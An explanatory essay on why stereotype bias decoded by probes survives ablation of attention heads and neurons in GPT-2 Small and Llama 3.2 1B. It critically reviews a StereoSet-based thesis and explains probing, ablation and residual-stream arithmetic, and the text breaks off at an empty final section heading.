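# The ablation paradox: why bias that a probe can read survives the removal of heads and neurons

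## Probes, ablations and the residual stream

A classifier trained on a language model's internal activations can often tell a stereotyped sentence from its opposite. Yet when researchers ablate, or switch off, the attention heads or neurons on which the classifier relies most, the model may still favour stereotyped text almost as strongly. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) encountered this ablation paradox after ablating selected neurons.

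Language models absorb stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession from the human-written text they are trained on. One way to measure this is to compare the probability a model gives a stereotyped sentence with the probability it gives a matching sentence that goes against the stereotype. If researchers could find where in the network the preference arises, they might be able to remove it there without retraining the whole model. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, is meant to find the place, and ablation, which switches off heads or neurons, is meant to confirm it. The two can disagree because of how the parts of a model combine into an output.

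### The output as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In GPT-2 Small, one of the two models D'Souza examined, this vector has 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position.

Twelve layers then work on the vector, each with two kinds of machinery. An attention head looks back over the tokens so far, gives each a weight, and brings a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in every layer. A feed-forward layer handles one position at a time: it expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function and projects the result back down to 768. Those 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and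 colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer's output as a sum over its neurons, each of which contributes a fixed vector in proportion to its activation. (The word is slippery. D'Souza also uses "neuron" for a single number in an attention head's output, which is a different object.)

Neither kind of machinery replaces the vector it receives. A skip connection carries the input past the layer unchanged, and the layer's output goes on top. GPT-2 normalises the input before each step, so a step has the form

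x + f(LN(x))

where f is the attention or feed-forward computation and LN, layer normalisation, brings the vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream.

Write x₀ for the embedding, a₁ for the summed output of the heads in layer 1 and m₁ for the output of its feed-forward layer. After layer 1 the stream is x₀ + a₁ + m₁. Layer 2 adds a₂ and m₂ to that, and so on up to the top:

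x₁₂ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

The final stream is the embedding plus the output of every component that wrote to it. In GPT-2 Small, each attention output a is a sum of 12 head outputs, so the final vector is a sum of 157 terms: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. Later terms depend on earlier ones. For example, the heads of layer 2 compute a₂ from a stream that already contains x₀, a₁ and m₁.

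To predict the next token, the model normalises the final vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each item in the vocabulary, which gives that item's logit. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split a logit, or the difference between two logits, into one contribution per component. After "The nurse said that", for example, a single head might raise the logit of "she" by 2 relative to that of "he".

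Normalisation makes the split slightly inexact, because its divisor depends on all the terms together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the divisor as constant for a given input, making it a scaling factor common to all terms. This works well for describing a single run, but removing a term changes the divisor, so the remaining terms contribute slightly more or less than before.

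### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records the activations at a chosen place, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The model's weights stay frozen. If the probe predicts the label on sentences it wasn't trained on, the attribute is decodable at that place.

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per class. With two classes, the weights reduce to a single direction in activation space, and the probe's prediction depends only on how far an activation lies along it. When the two classes are stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text, or two genders, that direction is a candidate for a bias direction, meaning one along which inputs differ by a social attribute or stereotype.

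A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers, so it can detect an attribute that shows only in the combination of several activations. This also makes its accuracy harder to interpret. The model may represent the attribute in a tangled form, or, as Barez and colleagues warn, the probe may be computing the attribute from other features. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels reflects its capacity to memorise more than anything about the model. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, and being cautious when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds.

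The probe in the ablation paradox is nonlinear, with two hidden layers, and D'Souza trained it on the outputs of the attention heads, not on the residual stream. Its accuracy shows that those outputs, taken together, carry information about stereotypes, but not whether the residual stream contains one direction that represents stereotype.

### Ablations

Component ablation replaces the output of one or more components with something uninformative while the rest of the model runs as usual. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes the component's term from the sum. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models react to ablation, notes that zeros typically lie outside the range of activations a model encountered in training, unless its training included randomly dropping layers. Behaviour may therefore change because later layers receive unfamiliar input, regardless of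 what information the component carried.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. Both keep the activations closer to normal than zero ablation does, but they remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the set of texts and preserve whatever is constant. This can hide bias. Suppose a head pushes towards "she" by the same amount after every occupation in a test set. Mean ablation over that set leaves the push unchanged, so the head looks harmless, whereas zero ablation removes it.

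One advantage specific to resampling is that the experimenter picks the other input. Replacing a head's output on "The nurse said that" with its output on "The plumber said that" changes the occupation and leaves the grammar alone. The results can also differ from those of mean ablation by more than noise, because the network is nonlinear. Mean ablation feeds one average activation through the rest of the network, while resampling feeds many real activations through and averages the results.

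Directional ablation cuts along another line. Given an activation h and a unit vector v, it subtracts from h its projection onto v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

If v does not have length 1, one divides the subtracted part by the square of v's length. For h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h·v is 2.6 and h' is (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with v is zero. Both coordinates changed, although the operation removed only one dimension of information. This is usual in the residual stream, where the architecture does not tie a meaningful direction to a single coordinate.

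In the residual stream, h·v is the sum of x₀·v, a₁·v, m₁·v and so on. Directional ablation sets this sum to zero no matter which components contributed to it, whereas zeroing a head removes that head's share along with everything else the head wrote. However, later layers can write along v again, and other directions may carry the same attribute, so erasure methods remove directions until no new probe of a given type succeeds.

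A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels, whereas a probe finds a direction for an attribute that a researcher chose in advance. An SAE is a small network that turns an activation (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small's stream) into a list several times longer, then rebuilds the activation from that list. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and having many non-zero entries at once. Each entry has its own direction, and an SAE feature is that direction together with its strength on a given input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while an SAE feature more often responds to one. According to Barez and colleagues, between 10% and 50% of the features in a badly tuned SAE may never or almost never activate, and others duplicate each other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, add that many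 different sparse decompositions can fit the same activations about equally well. A feature that fires on women's names is therefore part of one workable description of the activations, but the model may not compute in those units.

### Direct and total effects

Removing a component has consequences beyond the loss of its own term. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a model of one layer. Leaving normalisation aside, its final stream is

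x + a + F(x + a)

where a is the attention output and F the feed-forward layer. The attention output appears twice, once on its own and once inside F. Its direct effect is what the free-standing a adds to the logits. Its total effect is the change in the output when a disappears from both places and F responds to the altered input.

Suppose that, leaving the embedding aside, the attention output adds 2 to the lead of "she" over "he" and the feed-forward layer adds 1. If the attention output is removed, the feed-forward layer receives a different input and might add 2.5 instead. The lead then drops from 3 to 2.5, so the attention output has a direct effect of 2 but a total effect of 0.5. In other cases, the feed-forward layer could amplify the loss. A component with a negligible direct effect can also have a large total effect if later layers depend on it. An ordinary ablation lets the later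 layers recompute, so it measures the total effect, which can be small even when the direct contribution is large.

### What a high probe score licenses

Three questions about an attribute such as gender are easy to confuse: whether a probe can decode it from the activations, whether pushing the activations along its direction changes the model's output, and whether removing it changes the output. A representation is sufficient for a change in behaviour if pushing the activations along its direction causes the change, and necessary for a behaviour if removing it weakens the behaviour.

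A probe score measures only how well information can be decoded from a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues argue this using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates claims about association, the effects of intervening, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. A successful probe shows that the probability of refusal given the activations, p(y | h), differs from the overall probability of refusal, p(y). To tell whether the activations influence refusal, we need the probability of refusal when an experimenter sets them to a chosen value, p(y | do(h := h̃)). We can't determine this from p(y | h) alone, because something lower in the network could drive both the activations and the refusal.

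The same holds for stereotypes. An early layer encodes the word "nurse", and some activation in a middle layer varies with it, so a probe there predicts "she" with high accuracy. But a later head reads "nurse" from the residual stream by another route and determines the pronoun, so editing the probed activation doesn't change the pronoun.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The count depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of the causal hierarchy, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

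Intervening on a model's activations can reveal more than probing them, but different interventions test different things. To test whether a direction v is sufficient to produce a behaviour, a researcher can add a multiple of v to the activations, or copy an activation from a run in which the behaviour occurs into one in which it does not. If the behaviour then appears, the direction can be used to influence the output. This does not show that the model relies on v without the intervention, because v may mix several concepts, and adding a large multiple of it may affect the output through a pathway that ordinary text seldom uses.

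To test necessity, researchers instead damage a run in which the behaviour occurs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. If two heads are redundant, so that either is enough to make the model write "she", restoring one restores the behaviour, but removing one does not stop it. If the model needs both heads, removing either stops the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

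Barez and colleagues measure both necessity and sufficiency. Their necessity score is the fraction of a behaviour lost when a set of components is ablated, averaged over many prompts. Their sufficiency score measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the set is ablated, which is a stricter test than pushing activations along a direction. For both scores, they call for a matched random control, which applies the same operation to an equal number of randomly chosen components. Without this control, a drop in bias after zeroing fifty selected neurons might be no larger than the drop from zeroing any fifty.

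A model that prefers the stereotyped sentence in half of all pairs has no overall preference, so the effect of an ablation should be measured against the excess over 50%. An ablation that lowers the rate from 60% to 58% removes a fifth of that excess, although the rate itself falls by only about 3% in relative terms. The rate also changes only when the preference flips, so an ablation could narrow the gap in probability on every pair and barely change it. This is one reason why *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises using at least one continuous measure, such as a difference in logits or log-probabilities, alongside any discrete one.

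There is some disagreement over how much a successful ablation can establish. Joshi and colleagues reserve "necessary" for the claim that, for a specific input, the output would have been different without the component. They hold that this claim needs a model of what stays fixed, and that an average over prompts does not establish it. Researchers can make the comparison for a single input by rerunning the same sentence with the component switched off, which a medical trial cannot do with a patient. But they must still decide whether to let later layers react, which is again the choice between total and direct effects.

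*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls for converging evidence: copying an activation in restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. In the ablation paradox, the behaviour survives ablation, so the second condition is not met. Barez and colleagues state that unchanged behaviour after a removal cannot establish that the model does not use the information, because redundant representations or other pathways may sustain the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists redundant circuits and behaviour spread over a whole subspace among the complications of testing a single site. Zeroing one head in GPT-2 Small leaves 156 terms in the residual stream sum, and any of them may point partly in the same direction.

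## The StereoSet experiment on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2

In a thesis at UC Davis, D'Souza looked for the parts of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, that hold stereotypes, and tested whether disabling those parts makes the models less biased. Llama 3.2 1B is a newer model from Meta with 16 layers of 32 attention heads. In the first experiment, D'Souza ranked individual activations in GPT-2 and zeroed the top ones one at a time. In the second, D'Souza trained a probe on the attention heads of each model, estimated which activations the probe relied on, and zeroed those together. Both experiments used sentences and a measure of bias from the StereoSet benchmark.

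### StereoSet and its scores

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) paid crowdworkers in the United States to write short English texts about 321 groups and roles, covering gender, profession, race and religion. Each item is a triplet of a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated option. Half the items are fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "The Hispanic is usually ___", with "dirty", "clean" and "paper" as the options. In the other half, the options are whole follow-up sentences. After "Many people live in Ethiopia", the stereotype describes the people as thin and good at distance running, the anti-stereotype describes them as fat and unathletic, and the unrelated sentence is about cats. Five other workers labelled each triplet, and Nadeem and colleagues kept the 83% on which at least three agreed.

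The benchmark yields three scores. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, so 50 means no overall lean. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which it finds a meaningful option more probable than the unrelated one, and should be as near 100 as possible. The idealised score (iCAT) combines them:

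iCAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model scores 100 if it always prefers meaningful text and favors neither stereotypes nor anti-stereotypes, 50 if it chooses at random, and 0 if it always picks the stereotype. On fill-in sentences, D'Souza measured an LMS of 96.49 and an SS of 61.78 for GPT-2 Small, which gives a score of 96.49 × 38.22 / 50 = 73.76.

Treating 50 as the ideal on every item is debatable. Nadeem and colleagues give the example that a chef's food is more likely to be delicious than disgusting, although the score counts a preference for "delicious" as bias. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists pitfalls that threaten the validity of StereoSet and three other benchmarks as measures of stereotyping. Summarising that critique, *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Ma, Scheible and colleagues, 2023) mentions sentences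 that word swaps have made unnatural, and items that are misclassified or not really stereotypes. It adds that a model may favour a word because it is common in that context. An SS above 50 therefore reflects a mix of stereotyping, ordinary plausibility and word frequency, and a probe trained on the same labels learns from the same mix.

D'Souza used 2,106 fill-in items and 2,123 follow-up items, about a quarter of StereoSet. Nadeem and colleagues released this portion for development and kept the rest as a hidden test set.

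### Zeroing neurons one at a time

For the first experiment, D'Souza ran the fill-in sentences through GPT-2 Small and recorded three kinds of vector: the embeddings, the attention outputs of all 12 layers and the outputs of the 12 feed-forward layers. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of one of these vectors, not one of the feed-forward layers' internal neurons. D'Souza gave each coordinate a score for how much more strongly it responds to the stereotyped word than to the other two:

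score = ½ · (a_stereotype / a_anti-stereotype) + ½ · (a_stereotype / a_unrelated)

where each a is the coordinate's activation on that word. D'Souza averaged the scores separately for each target, so that sentences about Ethiopians, for example, did not mix with sentences about janitors.

The largest ratio, about 708,000, came from a coordinate of a feed-forward output in layer 7. D'Souza suggests that ratios this large indicate highly specialised "bias neurons", but a more likely explanation is division by a number close to zero. A coordinate with an activation of 0.3 on the stereotyped word and 0.0000005 on the anti-stereotyped one has a ratio of 600,000, even though the two activations differ by only about 0.3. The median ratio for attention outputs lay between 0.95 and 1.08, so the typical coordinate had nearly the same activation on both words.

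The averages are also hard to interpret. D'Souza treats a mean ratio of 1 as no contrast, but ratios average above 1 even when nothing favours either side. If a coordinate's two values are 2 and 1 on one item and 1 and 2 on the next, its ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25. The thesis does not report scores with the stereotype and anti-stereotype labels swapped, which would have shown how much of the pattern is an artefact of this averaging.

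D'Souza then zeroed the top 100 coordinates of each kind, one at a time, and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the stereotyped completion. On average, it fell by 0.01% for embeddings and attention outputs and by 0.03% for feed-forward outputs. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely, which is close to what one would expect if the direction of the effect were random. The text of the thesis gives a reduction of up to 2.38%, but the accompanying table gives a maximum of 0.71%. Neither effect would change the model's output much.

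D'Souza concludes that stereotypes arise from the collective activity of redundant circuits. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because a ranking driven by near-zero denominators may have picked coordinates that have little to do with stereotypes. The measure also tracks only the stereotyped word. If a coordinate raised "dirty" and lowered "clean" by the same small amount, its effect on the model's preference would be twice its effect on this measure. If it raised both words equally, it would not change the preference.

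### A probe on the attention heads

The second experiment adapts a method from Ma and colleagues. They froze six models from the BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and Flan-T5 families, trained a shallow classifier on top to detect stereotyped text, and estimated how much each attention head contributed to its accuracy. Roughly the top 15% to 30% of heads contributed most of it. They also reported that pruning such heads reduces a model's bias. None of the six models is decoder-only, so D'Souza tried the method on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which generate text from left to right and have no separate encoder.

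D'Souza turned each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers by taking the output of every head in every layer and keeping each coordinate's highest value on any token. With 64 coordinates per head, that makes 9,216 numbers per sentence for GPT-2 Small and 32,768 for Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza then joined each stereotyped sentence to its anti-stereotyped partner in random order, and the probe's task was to identify which was which, where guessing would be right half the time.

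The probe's two hidden layers had 1,024 and 512 units. During training, dropout randomly switched off 40% of the units in one layer and 20% in the other to discourage memorising. The best probe reached about 73% accuracy on GPT-2 Small and 80% on Llama. There were only 4,229 pairs to learn from, while the first layer of the GPT-2 probe alone has almost 19 million weights. D'Souza chose the design after a round of tuning, so the accuracies may be somewhat inflated if the same validation pairs were used both to choose the design and to measure its accuracy.

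D'Souza ranked the heads by their Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors that comes from game theory. Imagine starting with no heads and adding them back in random order, recording how much the accuracy rises as each one arrives. A head's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(heads before i, plus i) − v(heads before i)]

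where v is the accuracy with only those heads available. Suppose that two heads carry the same cue, and that accuracy is 50% with neither, 70% with either and 70% with both. Removing one head changes nothing, so a test that removes heads singly would rate both as useless. In the Shapley calculation, whichever head arrives first gains 20 points and the other gains none, so each has a value of 10. With 144 heads there are far too many orders to try, and D'Souza sampled 200 of them.

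D'Souza then repeated the calculation for individual coordinates within the top 10% of heads and kept those with positive values. In GPT-2 Small, this left about 400 "neurons". Removing whole heads in order of importance brought the probe down to 50% after about 20% of heads, and removing coordinates the same way did so after about 5%. The results for Llama were similar. D'Souza also removed coordinates at random as a baseline for the probe.

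### What happened to the model

Finally, D'Souza zeroed the top-ranked coordinates inside the models while they processed StereoSet, then recomputed the scores. The last column of this table gives the change as a share of the excess over 50.

| Model and items | SS before | SS after | Share of excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, fill-in | 61.78 | 61.68 | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 Small, follow-up | 50.16 | 50.02 | 88% (of 0.16 points) |
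| GPT-2 Small, average | 55.97 | 55.85 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fill-in | 64.72 | 64.25 | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, follow-up | 51.72 | 51.11 | 35% (of 1.72 points) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, average | 58.22 | 57.68 | 6.6% |

On average, the ablation removed about 2% of the excess in GPT-2 and 7% in Llama, and even these figures overstate its effect. GPT-2 had almost no lean on follow-up sentences before the ablation, so the fill-in sentences are the better test, and on those the ablation removed less than 1% of the excess. The net shift on fill-in sentences was about two pairs out of 2,106 for GPT-2 and about ten for Llama.

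Ablation barely reduced the models' general ability, with average LMS falling from 90.78 to 90.66 in GPT-2 and from 91.14 to 90.97 in Llama. D'Souza emphasises that iCAT improved in both models, by 0.11 and 0.81 points, and takes this to show that a "bias circuit" can be localised even if ablating it does little. GPT-2's whole improvement came from the follow-up sentences, because its fill-in iCAT stayed at 73.76.

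The follow-up scores deserve some caution. Nadeem and colleagues found that likelihoods worked poorly for scoring GPT-2 on these items, giving an LMS of only 61.5, so they trained a separate classifier instead. D'Souza used likelihoods and obtained an LMS of 85.07, but does not explain the difference. The fill-in scores look more reliable, because D'Souza's starting SS for GPT-2 is close to the 60.4 that Nadeem and colleagues measured on their test set.

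The thesis has no matched random control for the model, so a shift of two or even ten pairs may not be specific to the selected coordinates. It also does not report a continuous measure, such as the gap in log-probability between paired sentences.

### Why the probe could fail when the model did not

D'Souza attributes the mismatch to a bias direction that many components support and that skip connections carry past the ablated heads. A simpler explanation may be that the two ablations tested different things. D'Souza removed inputs from the probe without changing its weights, so the probe's collapse shows which inputs that particular classifier depended on.

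Suppose ten activations all carry the same cue, and training puts most of the probe's weight on one of them. Zeroing that one may drop the probe's accuracy to chance, even though the other nine still carry the cue and later layers of the model can use any of them. The probe might then give the same answer every time. Because the sentences come in random order, that answer would be right half the time, which matches the 50% in the experiment.

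D'Souza concludes from the collapse that stereotype representations are concentrated in a small subset of neurons. But D'Souza also reports that probes trained on individual layers did about as well as the probe trained on all of them. If a single layer is enough, deleting 5% of the coordinates across the network is unlikely to have removed the information. D'Souza did not train a new probe on the remaining 95%, which would have shown whether the information was still there.

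To calculate their Shapley values, Ma and colleagues instead masked heads inside the language model and measured how well it detected stereotypes, so their ranking reflects how removing a head affects later layers. But detecting stereotypes is a different task from preferring one sentence over another. Shapley rankings can identify heads that matter to a model's own judgements. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) reports that switching off highly ranked heads in BERT and RoBERTa often severely impaired the models' ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A ranking depends on the score being divided among the heads, and D'Souza used the accuracy of a separate classifier. Dividing up the model's SS would have been a more direct way to look for the heads behind its preferences, but far slower, because every step would require running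 the model again.

### Stereotypes or just words?

A side experiment also gives reason to doubt that the probe had learned to recognise stereotypes. D'Souza trained a probe only on GPT-2's token embeddings, averaged over each sentence. It reached 73.4%, about the same as the probe on all 144 heads, while position embeddings alone gave 52%. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so the average depends only on which words are present. D'Souza infers that stereotypical associations are present before the first layer. But the probe may simply have learned which words tend to appear in the stereotyped half of a StereoSet pair.

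The fill-in items make this easy because both sentences in a pair are identical up to the blank. GPT-2's heads attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so the activations before the blank are identical too, and they first differ at the word that fills it. Keeping each coordinate's highest value across tokens then preserves any spike that this word produces, wherever it occurs.

Nadeem and colleagues provide evidence that the words themselves are informative. Different crowdworkers often chose similar words. "Smelly", "uneducated" and "lazy" are among the most characteristic words for race, and "terrorist" appears in 20% of the stereotypes about Muslims. Stereotypes also tend to be more negative than their counterparts. On the development items, always picking the more negative option would select the stereotype 66.9% of the time for follow-up sentences and 56.4% for fill-in ones. For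 race, the figure is about 70% for both. D'Souza's embedding probe also did best on race, at 78%. Negativity alone does not get a probe to 73% overall, but negativity and some memorised vocabulary together might. If the 400 neurons helped the probe to recognise insults, there is little reason to expect GPT-2's preference for stereotypes to depend on them.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a version of the random-label check that can detect this kind of shortcut. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by memorising words. For example, "walk" might always be labelled an adjective. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

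A control task for StereoSet could give each attribute word a random number and relabel every pair so that the word with the higher number counts as the stereotype. If the same probe still reached 70% accuracy on unseen pairs, recurring words could account for most of its original 73%. If it stayed near 50%, it would be unlikely to have memorised individual words, but it could still be responding to negative words in general. D'Souza ran no control task, and this omission is more serious with a multilayer probe. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy, and dropout, which D'Souza relied on, often failed to make the multilayer probes more selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also used one of Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probes, at its default settings,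 as an example of low selectivity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are artificial, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. The best solution is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another test suggested the opposite. A high control score can arise because the representation makes word identity easy to read, in which case the probe is not solely responsible.

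These objections matter less for StereoSet, where the shortcut in question is word identity, whether the embedding or the probe supplies it. Researchers can also adapt the control to whatever shortcut seems likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on successive steps of a model's reasoning, where a probe might recognise how far along a step is. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position. The probes at the layers used for the main results all beat this control, by average margins of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, so they had picked up more than position.

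### When bias probes look better or worse than they are

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show how much a bias probe's score depends on the test sentences. Their linear probes predicted demographic groups, such as man or woman, rather than stereotypes. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When every sentence named a group, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of six models and four attributes. When only 30% did, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, and was 0.70 for gender in GPT-2 Small.

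The second setting is meant to resemble realistic text, but the drop is mostly a consequence of its design. The other 70% of the sentences came from neutral templates ("person" in place of "man" or "woman"), and Hai and Li gave them random labels. No probe could predict those. With α as the fraction of sentences that name a group, and s as the distance between the two groups' activations relative to their spread, the highest possible AUC is

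α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms correspond to the cases in which both sentences in a comparison name a group, only one does, or neither does. If the groups are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1. At α = 0.3 the terms are then 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, which add up to 0.755. The measured values fall 0.03 to 0.08 short of that, a gap Hai and Li put down to training on only 300 sentences.

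For the same reason, a failed probe is poor evidence that a model is unbiased. Hai and Li calculate that, with 300 sentences, at least 5% to 6% must name a group before a test can reliably detect anything, however distinct the groups are. A linear probe also measures straight-line distance, so if activations lie on a curved surface, two groups that are far apart along it can still look close. Hai and Li derive a limit for a sphere with curvature κ, where the apparent distance cannot exceed the diameter, 2/√κ. They confirmed this on artificial data but treat it only as a rough guide for language models, where curvature is hard to measure.

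A nonlinear probe is subject to the same limit on unlabelled text, since the formula applies to every classifier. On the real models, a probe with one hidden layer typically did slightly worse than a linear one, with a median difference of 0.015. D'Souza had many more examples, so a nonlinear probe may have been worth using, but the thesis includes no linear probe for comparison. Its 73% is not equivalent to Hai and Li's 0.70, because every StereoSet pair has a meaningful label, however noisy, so random labels cannot explain why D'Souza's probe was wrong on about a quarter of them.

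One of Hai and Li's further tests comes closer to separating stereotypes from words. They trained probes only to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, with each profession appearing equally often with both, then applied them to neutral sentences about people in 16 professions. The probes' scores distinguished stereotypically male professions from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The probes could not have memorised which professions go with which gender, because nothing in their training data linked the two. Training a probe directly on the neutral sentences gave a perfect 1.000, but this is weaker evidence because Hai and Li's usual procedure separates combinations of profession and template, so the same profession can appear in both training and test sentences. For StereoSet, the corresponding precaution would be to test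 the probe only on attribute words absent from its training data.

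## The skip-connection explanation, worked through

D'Souza explains the paradox with a "pathway hypothesis". On this view, stereotype information lies along a bias direction in the residual stream, and so many neurons contribute to it that zeroing 400 leaves most of it in place. The signal can also bypass any damaged layer, because it is already present in the token embeddings, skip connections carry it upwards, and later attention heads can read it and write it into the stream again.

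### Shares of a projection

Part of this argument is simple arithmetic. Let v be a bias direction of length 1. Because the final stream is a sum of component outputs, as Ferrando and colleagues write it, its projection onto v is also a sum:

x₁₂·v = x₀·v + (sum of all head outputs)·v + (sum of all feed-forward outputs)·v

Zeroing some heads directly removes only the share of the projection that those heads wrote. The terms from other components keep their values until the change affects later layers.

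Suppose the embedding contributes 3.0 to the projection, the heads together contribute 2.0 and the feed-forward layers contribute 1.0, for a total of 6.0. Zeroing heads that carry 0.5 leaves 5.5 in the stream, a loss of about 8%. But a probe that reads only those heads now receives the same zeros for every sentence, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

The thesis's ablation was limited in the same way. D'Souza zeroed only coordinates of the head outputs and left the embeddings and feed-forward outputs in place. With the numbers above, even zeroing all 144 heads would leave 4.0 of the 6.0.

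The 400 coordinates are also only about 4.3% of the 9,216 in the heads' output. Each coordinate writes its own fixed vector to the stream, so the same arithmetic applies. On average, 400 coordinates picked at random would carry 4.3% of the heads' 2.0, or 1.4% of the total. The split between components is invented, so this figure is not an estimate for GPT-2. But it shows that we should expect a tiny effect even from coordinates with no special connection to bias.

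### Why the stereotype score moves even less

Because the stereotype score (SS) changes only when a preference flips, it can stay the same even when the signal changes. For example, if the stereotype leads by 4, 1 and −2 in log-probability across three pairs, the model prefers it in two of the three. An ablation that shrinks every lead by a twelfth, or even by half, changes none of the signs, so the score is unchanged.

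An ablation that lowers every lead by the same amount does flip pairs, starting with those that have the narrowest leads. If the leads follow a normal distribution, GPT-2's SS of 61.78 on fill-in sentences puts the average lead 0.30 standard deviations above zero. Lowering every lead by a twelfth of that average, or about 8%, would bring the score down to about 60.8, which reduces its excess over 50 by about the same percentage.

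The actual score fell by only 0.10 points. That fits a uniform drop of less than 1% of the average lead, but it also fits proportional shrinkage of any size with a few stray flips. Only the average change in log-probability would distinguish the two.

### Problems in the thesis's own working

D'Souza illustrates the hypothesis with a stream of four numbers and a bias direction of (1, 1, 0, 0). After the first layer the stream is (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3), and its signal strength is (1.3 + 0.7)/2 = 1.0. The high-ranking neurons supply (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Zeroing them leaves (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3), with a strength of 0.5.

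Halving the signal is a large effect, which fits poorly with removing 2% of GPT-2's average excess. Under the normal approximation, halving the average lead would lower the fill-in score to about 56. If the ablation instead halved every lead, the score could stay the same, but then the ablation would have worked well and SS would have failed to show it.

The example is also inconsistent with redundancy. The embedding alone has a strength of 1.0, and the first layer's update, (0.1, −0.1, 0.5, −0.2), adds nothing along the bias direction. If the zeroed neurons contribute 0.5 along that direction, the rest of the layer must contribute −0.5. Redundancy would require those other components to add to the bias, but here they reduce it.

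The general formula in the thesis has a different fault. It subtracts from the bias direction v its projection onto each zeroed neuron, but ablation changes the stream's component along v and leaves v unchanged. Subtracting the projections one at a time also counts any overlap between neurons more than once.

Another slip affects the skip connection itself. The thesis gives the attention step as

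LN(x) + MHA(LN(x))

where MHA is the attention computation, and it treats the feed-forward step the same way. GPT-2 adds each output to x, not to LN(x), as D'Souza correctly states earlier in the thesis. Normalising the skip path would undermine the hypothesis, because each step would rescale everything written before it. If every step wrote a vector as large as the normalised stream and unrelated to it, the next normalisation would divide the older content by √2. By the last of GPT-2 Small's 24 steps, the embedding would be about 3,000 times smaller than the newest contribution. The real architecture has no such decay, so this is an error in the derivation and not evidence against the hypothesis.

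A more serious gap is that D'Souza never estimates v in the residual stream or measures the projection onto it before and after the ablation. Without those measurements, we can't tell how much of the signal, if any, the 400 coordinates carried. D'Souza acknowledges that the nonlinear probe may have found structure that no single vector can represent.

### What a skip connection cannot carry

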